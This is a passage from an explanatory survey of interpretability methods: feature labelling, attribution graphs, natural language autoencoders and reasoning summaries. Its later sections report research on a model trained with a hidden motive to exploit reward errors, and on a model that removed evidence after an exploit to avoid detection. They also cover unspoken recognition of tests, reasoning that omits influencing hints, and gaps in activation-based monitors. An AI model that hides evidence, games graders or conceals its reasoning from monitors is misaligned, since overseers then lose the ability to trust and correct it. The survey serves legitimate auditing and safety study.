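To test how common this was, the researchers used four collections totaling 624,712 sentences. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random draw. Some of the top tens came from random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of all 768 neurons.

| Ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
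|---|---|---|
| Highest values for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest values for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% |

Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the study gives no confidence intervals. With so few sets, the true rates for neurons and random directions could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Even so, random directions produced patterns far more often than random sentences did. A convincing pattern is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a special role in the network.

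Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is that each collection covers a narrow range of language. A simple classifier could identify from BERT's activations which collection most sentences came from, so the highest values belong to different kinds of sentence in each collection.

Another possible explanation for the illusion is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another, even if the direction means nothing. The researchers measured how closely these sentences resembled their nearest neighbours. The average score was 0.026 for directions in which annotators saw a pattern and 0.010 for the others. The difference is statistically reliable, but both scores are close to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is unclear how much of the illusion this explains.

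The last cause is people's readiness to see patterns. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per set, while another found 1.6. A few odd sentences also kept turning up. The most unusual 1% of Quora questions supplied 48% of the top Quora examples. But the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the odd sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues use "local" and "global" to describe how activations are arranged, not whether an explanation covers one output or many. They call a concept *global* if it becomes more common along some direction from any starting point in the space of activations, *dataset-level* if this works only in the region that one dataset occupies, and *local* if its sentences form a cluster with no such direction.

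The study did find some global directions. The researchers sorted each collection into five groups by a neuron's value and counted common words in each group. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. For 1.9% of pairs this happened in all four collections, far more than chance would produce. The researchers found these patterns by looking at the whole range of values, and would probably have missed them by looking only at the top ten.

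### Wider samples and scored labels

Researchers now often label the units of sparse autoencoders and similar tools instead of neurons. They call these units *features*, which here means something inside the network, not an input such as income. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, displays each feature with its top examples and with others at several levels of activation between the maximum and zero. The examples come from four public datasets. The display also lists the words the feature makes more or less likely as output.

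This addresses both faults of the top ten, but the labels can still be wrong. The researchers thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. For addition, they could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They expect labelling to be much harder for features related to refusing requests, where no such complete check exists.

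Another response is to score the labels. One language model writes a label from some examples, and another uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested four scoring methods on two models. Average scores were fairly steady, but scores for individual features were not. Under three of the methods, with a new random set of examples from the same collection, the ten best-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance, or less. The fourth method gave inconsistent scores even when only the wording of the labels changed. Scores can therefore provide some evidence about a large set of labels, but they are poor evidence for any one label.

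A label can also be accurate for the texts it was based on and fail on others. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) studied features of the language model Gemma 3 that responded to the same meaning in English and Russian. The features' labels came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. Late in the network, these features did not respond to 7.3% of reworded English sentences and 30.1% of Serbian translations. Some of this gap comes from selecting only features that had already responded to the English original.

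The features missed 25.6% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% in Cyrillic. Selection cannot explain this difference, because the two scripts represent the same sentences letter for letter. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" missed a sentence about a Polish skier only when it was written in Cyrillic. Someone using such a feature to monitor a model could not tell from its label that it would miss the Cyrillic version. Karne did not check whether a more general feature responded instead, so the model may still have represented the meaning.

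A collection may lack the texts that activate a feature most strongly, but generating such texts can lead to narrower labels. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write texts that activate a feature as strongly as possible. For 31% of 512 features, the best of eight generated texts activated the feature more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 million tokens (words or fragments of words). But labels based on generated texts recognised only 38% of other passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for labels based on the collection. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety in the generated texts, although choosing more varied ones did not close the gap.

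A feature's most extreme values can lead readers away from a useful label. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labelled "monetary values and financial information" that has a very high value on the marker that opens every text. A reader who relied on this top example alone would label the feature "start of text". But artificially raising the feature's value changed the model's output in a way that fitted the financial label.

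That experiment tested what the feature does, which examples alone cannot establish. Even if a label is accurate on every collection, the network may not have used the feature to produce a particular output.

### A diagram of the steps behind one output

An *attribution graph* is a local explanation that tries to show the steps a language model took to produce one token of output on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku outputs "Austin". The graph for this output contains a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" and a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

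Ameisen and colleagues describe how to make such a graph:

1. Train a stand-in for the parts of the network that process each token separately. The stand-in, a *cross-layer transcoder*, imitates their outputs with a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. The one for Haiku has 30 million features.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and copy its attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Add *error nodes* to supply whatever the stand-in fails to reproduce.
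3. Draw a node for each active feature, input token, error and likely output, and calculate the connections between them.
4. Prune the nodes and connections with little influence on the output.
5. Group the remaining features by hand and label the groups.

The strength of a connection from feature *s* to feature *t* is

*A* = *a* × *w*

where *a* is the value of *s* on this prompt and *w* is the weight between the two features. The connections into a feature add up to its total input, so they are attributions for one internal step.

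On prompts where a small research model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, its largest stand-in had the same top prediction only 50% of the time without the corrections in step 2. With the corrections, the two models' outputs match exactly. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the stand-in works in the same way as the research model.

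Researchers therefore also have to change features inside the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed Haiku's "Texas" features and activated "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku used an intermediate step about the state. Some other tests are less demanding. If a graph directly connects two features, suppressing one will almost certainly affect the other as predicted, because of how the researchers intervene.

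A broader check on 20 prompts compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of switching the first feature off. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.72. One layer after a small disturbance, the stand-in model responded much as the original did, but the differences grew over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable about neighbouring steps than about long chains.

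### What pruning and grouping remove

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues add up each node's influence on the output along every path. Suppose the output "Austin" gets 60% of its input from a "say Austin" feature and 40% directly from "Texas", and "say Austin" gets 70% of its input from "Texas". The influence of "Texas" is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82. The default settings keep the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence, then the connections that account for about 98% of the influence among those nodes.

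This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of connections by a factor of about 500, while the behaviour explained falls by 20%. For one prompt, which asked for an acronym, the researchers give results at several settings. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that the graph accounts for, with removed nodes counted as errors:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
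|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The default graph for this prompt leaves 30% of that input unexplained. It is also small compared with many pruned graphs, which still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. *DifFRACT* (2026), which makes such graphs for an image generator, reports medians of 310 and 493 nodes after pruning, depending on whether the graph explains an image feature or a text feature.

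The choice of pruning method matters most for the small graphs that people can read. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), three gradient-based methods performed differently when they could keep only a few features, but about equally well when they could keep 400 or more. Another method ranked features by the effect of removing each one alone. Most removals had no effect because other features made up for the loss, so the method's choices were random beyond the first couple of hundred features. A feature can therefore belong to a group that matters even if removing that feature alone has no effect.

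Grouping then turns the pruned graph into the simple diagram that most readers see. Ameisen and colleagues combine features that play the same role on the prompt. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter matters for the acronym. The "Michael Jordan" group in another diagram includes a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Such a group may be reasonable for that prompt, but a reader could easily assume that its label describes what every feature in it means in general.

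The researchers chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these final diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but "boring" parts, such as features indicating that a prompt is about mathematics. The completeness scores therefore apply to the pruned graphs, not the diagrams. Lindsey and colleagues call the diagrams "subjectively determined simplifications" and publish interactive versions of the fuller graphs, so readers can look up what a diagram omits.

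Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping of features, but no method they tested could handle every case. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses additional prompts to help cluster the features, and *ADAG* (2026) automates both the grouping and the descriptions. Automation makes the choices repeatable, but grouping still discards the differences within each group. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts still derive the final diagram.

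### What the graphs leave unexplained

Some omissions come from the stand-in, so a better display could not restore them. The largest stand-in for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model. In a graph, this error appears as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no explanation themselves. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

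The graphs also don't explain the attention patterns they copy. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, when asked which year the Second World War ended. According to the graph, it answered "B" because of a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph doesn't show how Haiku recognised 1945 as the right answer, because that step happened through attention.

By default, the graph also leaves out inactive features, although they can be decisive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku invents an answer about a familiar name, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

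Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Readers who judge the method by these examples will overestimate how often it works.

Readers of a chosen example may overestimate how general its mechanism is. In one case, the language model Haiku had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the line, and when researchers changed these features, the line ended differently. This is evidence that Haiku planned the rhyme in that poem. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku did not plan the others or the stand-in model used to study it lacked the right features, so the example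 does not show how Haiku usually writes poetry.

### Why the graphs do not add up to a global account

A graph explains one token, so a reply of 300 tokens would need 300 graphs. Combining them is difficult because similar steps often involve different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each candidate was active on only some. Larger stand-in models had even more specialised features. Two graphs may therefore describe the same mechanism without sharing a feature.

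The stand-in's weights offer another route, because they are the same for every prompt. But features that are never active together can still have large weights between them, and these have no effect on the model's behaviour. To filter them out, Ameisen and colleagues adjust the weight *V* from feature *s* to feature *t* by how often the two are active together:

adjusted weight = *V* × E[*aₛ* *aₜ*] / E[*aₜ*]

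Here *aₛ* and *aₜ* are the features' values and E is the average over many texts. If the two features are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. The adjustment makes the connections much easier to interpret, but it can also remove important ones. For example, if one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the adjustment removes the connection between them. The weights also leave out any effect one feature has on another through attention.

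The researchers had more success with a narrow range of inputs. For 36 + 59, Haiku works out the last digit along one path and the approximate size along another, then combines them into 95. When the researchers restricted the weights to features that are active on sums of two numbers below 100, most connections made sense and formed a more general version of the same mechanism. This is a global explanation of addition in the stand-in, and it was possible because they could list every input. They cannot do that for poetry or refusals.

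Other researchers have used the method since Anthropic released tools for it in May 2025. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. Comparing the shapes of graphs instead of their contents is one way to avoid the problem of matching features. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) does this for language models that answer questions from documents they look up. Correct answers tended to have deeper and more connected graphs, while answers that the paper classes as unfaithful had fragmented ones. This general finding about many outputs may help to detect bad answers, but it does not identify the step at which any of them went wrong.

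## Translating internal activity into sentences

Labelling features and assembling attribution graphs takes a lot of work, and readers still have to interpret the result. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) instead produces a few short passages of English about a single activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. Such a description is an explanation filter that rewords, so it can add things that were never in the activation.

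### One model describes, another rebuilds

An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the language model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the original model on some text and copy its activation for one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through. Scale the activation to a length of 1.
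2. Insert it into the verbalizer's prompt, where the numerical code for a word would normally go. The verbalizer produces four or five short passages.
3. Give only these passages to the reconstructor, which outputs an activation of its own.
4. Measure the squared distance between the two activations, and adjust both copies to reduce it.

The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

*L* = E[ ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖² ]

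where *h* is the original activation, *z* the text, *R*(*z*) the rebuilt activation and E the average over many activations and texts. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / E[ ‖*h* − *h̄*‖² ]

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If always outputting the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor being tested has an error of 0.15, its FVE is 0.7.

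The loss does not require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This initial training gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its initial writing style.

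*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that successful rebuilding shows only that the text identifies the activation. An FVE of 0.7 therefore does not mean that 70% of the description is true. Suppose a model had just two activations, one for texts about dogs and one for texts about bread. If the verbalizer produced "bread" for the dog texts and "dogs" for the bread texts, the reconstructor could learn the swap and rebuild both activations perfectly, giving an FVE of 1 even though every description was false.

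Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor does not depend much on exact wording. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words. It would not detect the swap in the example, because translating "bread" into the French "pain" still gives a false description of a text about dogs.

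### Evidence that the descriptions are useful

The best evidence for NLAs comes from cases that the researchers could check in another way. One was the rhyme with "grab it", which they tested again on Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and newer model than Haiku. At the end of the first line, before the model had produced the second, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the reconstructor on the original and edited descriptions and added the difference between the two results to Opus's activation.

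When the addition was strong enough, Opus stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus.

The edited description in the rhyme experiment contained the word "mouse", so the edit may just have made that word more likely, which would be a simpler explanation than a changed plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the edit did not name the output. They asked Opus for a random odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match, Opus gave odd numbers much more often.

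The researchers conclude that the description captured what Opus believed about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that the altered state affected the choice, but notes that the state could equally represent the instructions or be a tendency towards a particular output. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

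The most convincing case did not depend on interpreting a "belief". Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to prompts entirely in English. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue, appeared in the prompt. Opus still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different foreign language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before Opus used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

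This pattern led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Because they could check the data directly, their finding doesn't depend on the accuracy of the descriptions that prompted the search.

Anthropic also tested NLAs on a version of Haiku 3.5 that it had given a hidden motive of exploiting known errors in the system that scored the model's answers during training. An AI agent had to discover the motive without access to the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other tools. The result depended on the layer, as explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the odd behaviours but not the motive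 behind them.

### How many of the claims are false

In the rhyme example, the NLA's description of the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in it. To find out how common such inventions are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had another model compare each claim with the text:

| Type of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
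|---|---|---|
| Theme | the text is about records of a Korean dynasty | 64% |
| Named entity | it mentions a particular Korean king | 28% |
| Specific detail | it contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were still related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a real chronicle of the period that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim from a description made the rebuilt activation less accurate than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims in a given description were false.

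All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. For a claim about the model's internal state, such as that it suspects a trick, there is nothing to compare. Nobody has directly measured the error rates for such claims, which could be lower or higher than those for claims about the text.

The NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models have even higher error rates. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that 76% to 93% of these NLAs' claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. The test counted a claim as unsupported if the text did not state or imply it, so some of the unsupported claims may be correct about the model, such as a claim about a word it expected next.

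Yet the same descriptions were informative. When Lek and colleagues gave another language model only a description and ten possible continuations of the original text, it chose the right one at least 96% of the time. One of their examples shows how both results can be true. The text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave three invented names instead. A reader could still tell that the text was about someone's real name, which may be enough to choose the right continuation.

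Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as the FVE rose. They attribute part of the problem to the loss, which can reward invented details that help the reconstructor and fail to reward true statements.

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The true statement "it points east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of east and west is zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is no better than before. Lek and colleagues therefore give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text. If the copy points roughly north-east, the reconstructor can use the statement to infer that the answer is east. With this method, Flow-NLA, the descriptions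 remained useful and unsupported claims grew less. The method still does not check whether a claim is true.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) directly rewarded the NLA for verifiably true claims and penalized it for verifiably false ones, using a judge model that compared each description with the text. Applying this reward for the last 50 rounds of training improved accuracy substantially. When they applied it throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is harder to prove false.

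### Starting from false descriptions

Since an NLA begins with another model's guesses, its later descriptions may reflect those guesses more than the activations. Lek and colleagues cite an August 2026 experiment in which researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. The researchers used Anthropic's published code and changed only the starting summaries.

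In one version, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but stopped within the first 12% of the main training. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used up space without helping the reconstructor. The researchers also tried summaries that expressed a love of Carthage in each point, and training removed nearly all of that. The method therefore has some protection against irrelevant opinions in the summaries.

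It had much less protection against falsehoods. For another version, the researchers asked Claude for summaries that were related to the text but untrue. An advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, became a text that traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages. They compared the resulting NLA with one that had started from normal summaries. A judge model scored the claims on 1,000 new texts, and "plausible" here means true of the text:

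| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after the main training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after the main training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Although 99.3% of its claims were implausible, the NLA with the false start rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal NLA. Anyone who judged the two by FVE alone would consider them nearly equal. The main training also reduced the plausibility of the normal NLA's claims by almost two thirds.

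The researchers suggest two reasons false descriptions could work so well. First, a few true words may be enough, because even the false summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each normal summary, the one about the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn, as in the example of dogs and bread.

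The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in Anthropic's configuration. The smaller dataset is probably not the main reason so few claims were plausible, because Lek and colleagues found a similar share of supported claims, about 7%, in the NLA that Anthropic released for the same model. Model size may matter more. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more accurate claims, despite a lower FVE of 0.61. Nobody has reported starting an NLA for a model of that size from false summaries. The result is therefore strong evidence against using the FVE as a measure of truth, but weak evidence about how much the Opus descriptions depend on their starting summaries.

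### Information from the model or from its input

Even a true description may reveal nothing about the model if it only repeats what a person could learn by reading the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) uses *privileged information* to mean what someone can learn only by looking inside the model. The paper tests LIT and Patchscopes, two methods older than NLAs that also insert activations into a language model and have it answer questions about them.

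Earlier research had judged these methods by questions such as which currency a country uses, where the input named only the country. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a model that saw the input text and no activations:

| Average accuracy | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Input text only | 64% | 68% |

A method can therefore do well on this test without extracting anything from the activations that the input did not already reveal.

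Li and colleagues designed a test whose questions could not be answered from the input alone. They trained a model on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and games, and kept these biographies out of the describing model's training. Both methods scored zero on every question, although the model under study had learned the answers. The researchers also ran the test with only the describing model trained on the biographies. A faithful description should then have contained none of the invented facts, but accuracy was between 12% and 50%. Lucky guesses account for some of this, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the describing model could have obtained these answers only from its own training.

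These experiments used models with eight billion parameters and did not include NLAs. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, so the two usually encode the same facts. This makes mistakes of this kind less likely to produce a wrong fact, but also harder to notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could draw conclusions that the activation does not contain. They also expect a language model with the full input to do well on all their tests of informativeness, which they use only to compare NLAs with one another.

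Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model has but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of these questions, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. This is better evidence of privileged information, at least relative to what Qwen could report. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either input, so an investigator with a stronger model would have had little use for the descriptions.

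Another of their tests deals more directly with why a model gave a particular answer. The researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the correct option, then one with the mark beside a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether the answer changed. A judge then had to tell from the NLA's description whether the mark had caused the error. Scores stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method raised them substantially.

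Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, an NLA can help identify what a model was representing, but a better description would not establish what caused the model's answer.

Longer training can remove useful information from the descriptions, as details that help the reconstructor displace details that help an investigator. Descriptions of Qwen's activations during mathematics problems mentioned a suitable technique more often early in training than at the end, although the FVE kept rising. Mentions of a book's period declined in the same way.

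### How developers use the descriptions

Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for their themes rather than for single claims, and its researchers try to confirm findings by other methods before relying on them. In one audit, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer in advance and ignored the tool's result. The researchers then made an attribution graph, which supported this account.

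NLAs have since become a common tool in Anthropic's pre-release audits. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers used them on Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its reply mentioned. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview removed evidence after an exploit, the NLA descriptions presented this as an attempt to avoid detection.

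Auditors also use NLAs to estimate how often a model recognises a test without saying so. For Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested such unspoken recognition on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The estimated rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that this would happen even if the activation represented only how artificial a prompt looked and not a belief about being tested.

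The percentages also depend on a filter. Producing hundreds of words for every token takes too much computation in long conversations, so the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each reply and counted the conversation as showing suspicion if any of their descriptions mentioned a test. On one test, which gave Opus an opportunity for blackmail, this method detected suspicion less often than Opus openly expressed it, because the sample mostly missed the few relevant sentences. An auditor therefore cannot treat the absence of a worrying description as evidence that the model had no worrying thoughts.

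One way to cover more of a conversation is to average the activations of neighbouring tokens and describe the average. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging made a secret word, which was most visible at a single point, harder to detect. It also made it easier to detect that Qwen had invented a fact, as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the invented passage.

Demand for such tools is growing because the text that models write before answering may become a less complete record of their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from seeking a complete account of how networks compute to safety research that could be useful within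 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text on models in use, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

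## Summaries of a language model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. People read this text, the *reasoning trace*, as a local explanation of the answer. The trace is already in ordinary language, whereas descriptions produced from activations require translation. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not show the trace to users of their commercial models, who at best see a shortened version called a *reasoning summary*.

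Suppose a bank employee gives a language model an applicant's file and asks whether to approve the loan. The model writes 200 sentences of reasoning and recommends a refusal. The employee sees a summary that mentions income, debt and missed payments. The written reasoning may not reflect the computation that led to the refusal, and the summary may not reflect the written reasoning. If the applicant's postcode was the deciding factor, it could have been left out of the reasoning, or included there but left out of the summary.

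A language model uses its reasoning trace as part of its input when it produces the answer, so the trace can affect the answer, though not necessarily in the way its wording suggests. An explanation method, by contrast, calculates attributions after the model has produced its output.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic show

Programmers who build products on Claude never receive its raw reasoning trace. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, they can request either a summary or an empty field. Models up to Claude Opus 4.6 return the summary by default. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return the empty field by default. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning does not receive it.

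Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as a reason for summarising a model's reasoning, and says the main benefit of omitting the reasoning is faster responses. Neither concerns how well people understand the answer. The company also says that summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but programmers cannot check this because the full reasoning in each response is encrypted. They send it back unread so that the model can continue from it. Customers pay for every token of the full reasoning, even if they see only a summary or none of it.

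OpenAI likewise does not return the text of its models' reasoning, which can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. In *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which discusses the older models o3 and o4-mini, the company gives safety as its reason for showing only summaries.

Sometimes even the summary is missing. On OpenAI's developer forum, JD42 reported in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* that one type of summary had stopped arriving. In another thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply describes missing summaries from o3 as "known and expected" for some requests, especially those that let the model use tools. A missing summary therefore doesn't mean that the model answered without reasoning.

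OpenAI makes the full reasoning trace available for gpt-oss, its family of models with downloadable weights, as *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains. Researchers who need full traces tend to use open models like these, but their results may not hold for the larger commercial models whose summaries most people read.

### Hints that the reasoning does not mention

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning omits an influence by planting one and checking whether the text mentions it. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, did this with 11 models in 9,154 trials. The models had to think step by step about multiple-choice questions, most of which contained a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a tag that marked option B as verified or a remark that a usually reliable user believed the answer was B. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of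 the 1,908 trials without further instructions.

This figure is easy to misread because it includes hints that the models ignored. If a model correctly chooses A without mentioning the tag on B, it has left out nothing that explains its answer. The cases in which the model chose the hinted option matter more. There were 1,281 of these among the 5,788 trials in the main experiment, and in 382 of them (30%) the model did not mention the hint.

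The 30% combines three sets of instructions, one of which told the models to look for hints and report them. Mehta counted every reply under that instruction as a mention, so all 382 silent cases come from the other two sets, where they make up 10% of the trials. Some of these may be coincidences. The models chose the other two wrong options 1,075 times, or about 540 times each, so they would probably have chosen the hinted option a few hundred times without any hint.

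Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed a hint. In the trials without further instructions, they said they had 99.4% of the time, and Mehta concludes that they had left the hints out deliberately. That conclusion goes too far, because the follow-up question mentioned hints and the models could still draw on the original text when answering it. Mehta acknowledges that models might report noticing a hint simply because someone asked about hints.

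Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Instructing them to report hints had a large effect, but it also seemed to produce false reports. When a question contained no hint, 68.2% of replies still counted as mentioning one. Mehta identified mentions by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice" and did not check the results by hand, so a reply such as "I notice no hints" would count. The true rate of false reports may therefore be much lower.

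The rates also differed widely between models. Without further instructions, GPT-5.2 mentioned 2% of hints and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned 48.5%. Mehta lists seven of the 11 as chat models, whose step-by-step text was probably part of the visible reply and not a separate trace. The study is good evidence that step-by-step reasoning can omit an influence, but it does not reliably estimate how often this happens in the traces that companies summarise.

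### Steps that made no difference

A trace can also contain reasoning that had no effect on the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated when nine open models settled on an answer. At each step, they used the model's activations to estimate how much probability it gave to the correct answer, and checked whether the written text had reached that answer. The internal estimate and the text agreed at 61.9% of steps on average. In 58% of the mismatches, the estimate had stopped changing but the deliberation in the text continued. Replacing the text of such steps left the accuracy of the final answers almost unchanged.

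Li and colleagues accept that these steps may serve a purpose that their measure does not capture. For example, someone who has worked out an answer may still check it, and a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged. Still, a user who assumes that the model reached its answer where the text first states it will often place the decision too late.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step contributed. They had the model complete its solution 50 times from the point just before a step and 50 times from the point just after it, and counted how often it reached the same answer as in the original solution. The *advantage* of a step is the difference:

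*A* = *P*(same answer, starting after the step) − *P*(same answer, starting before the step)

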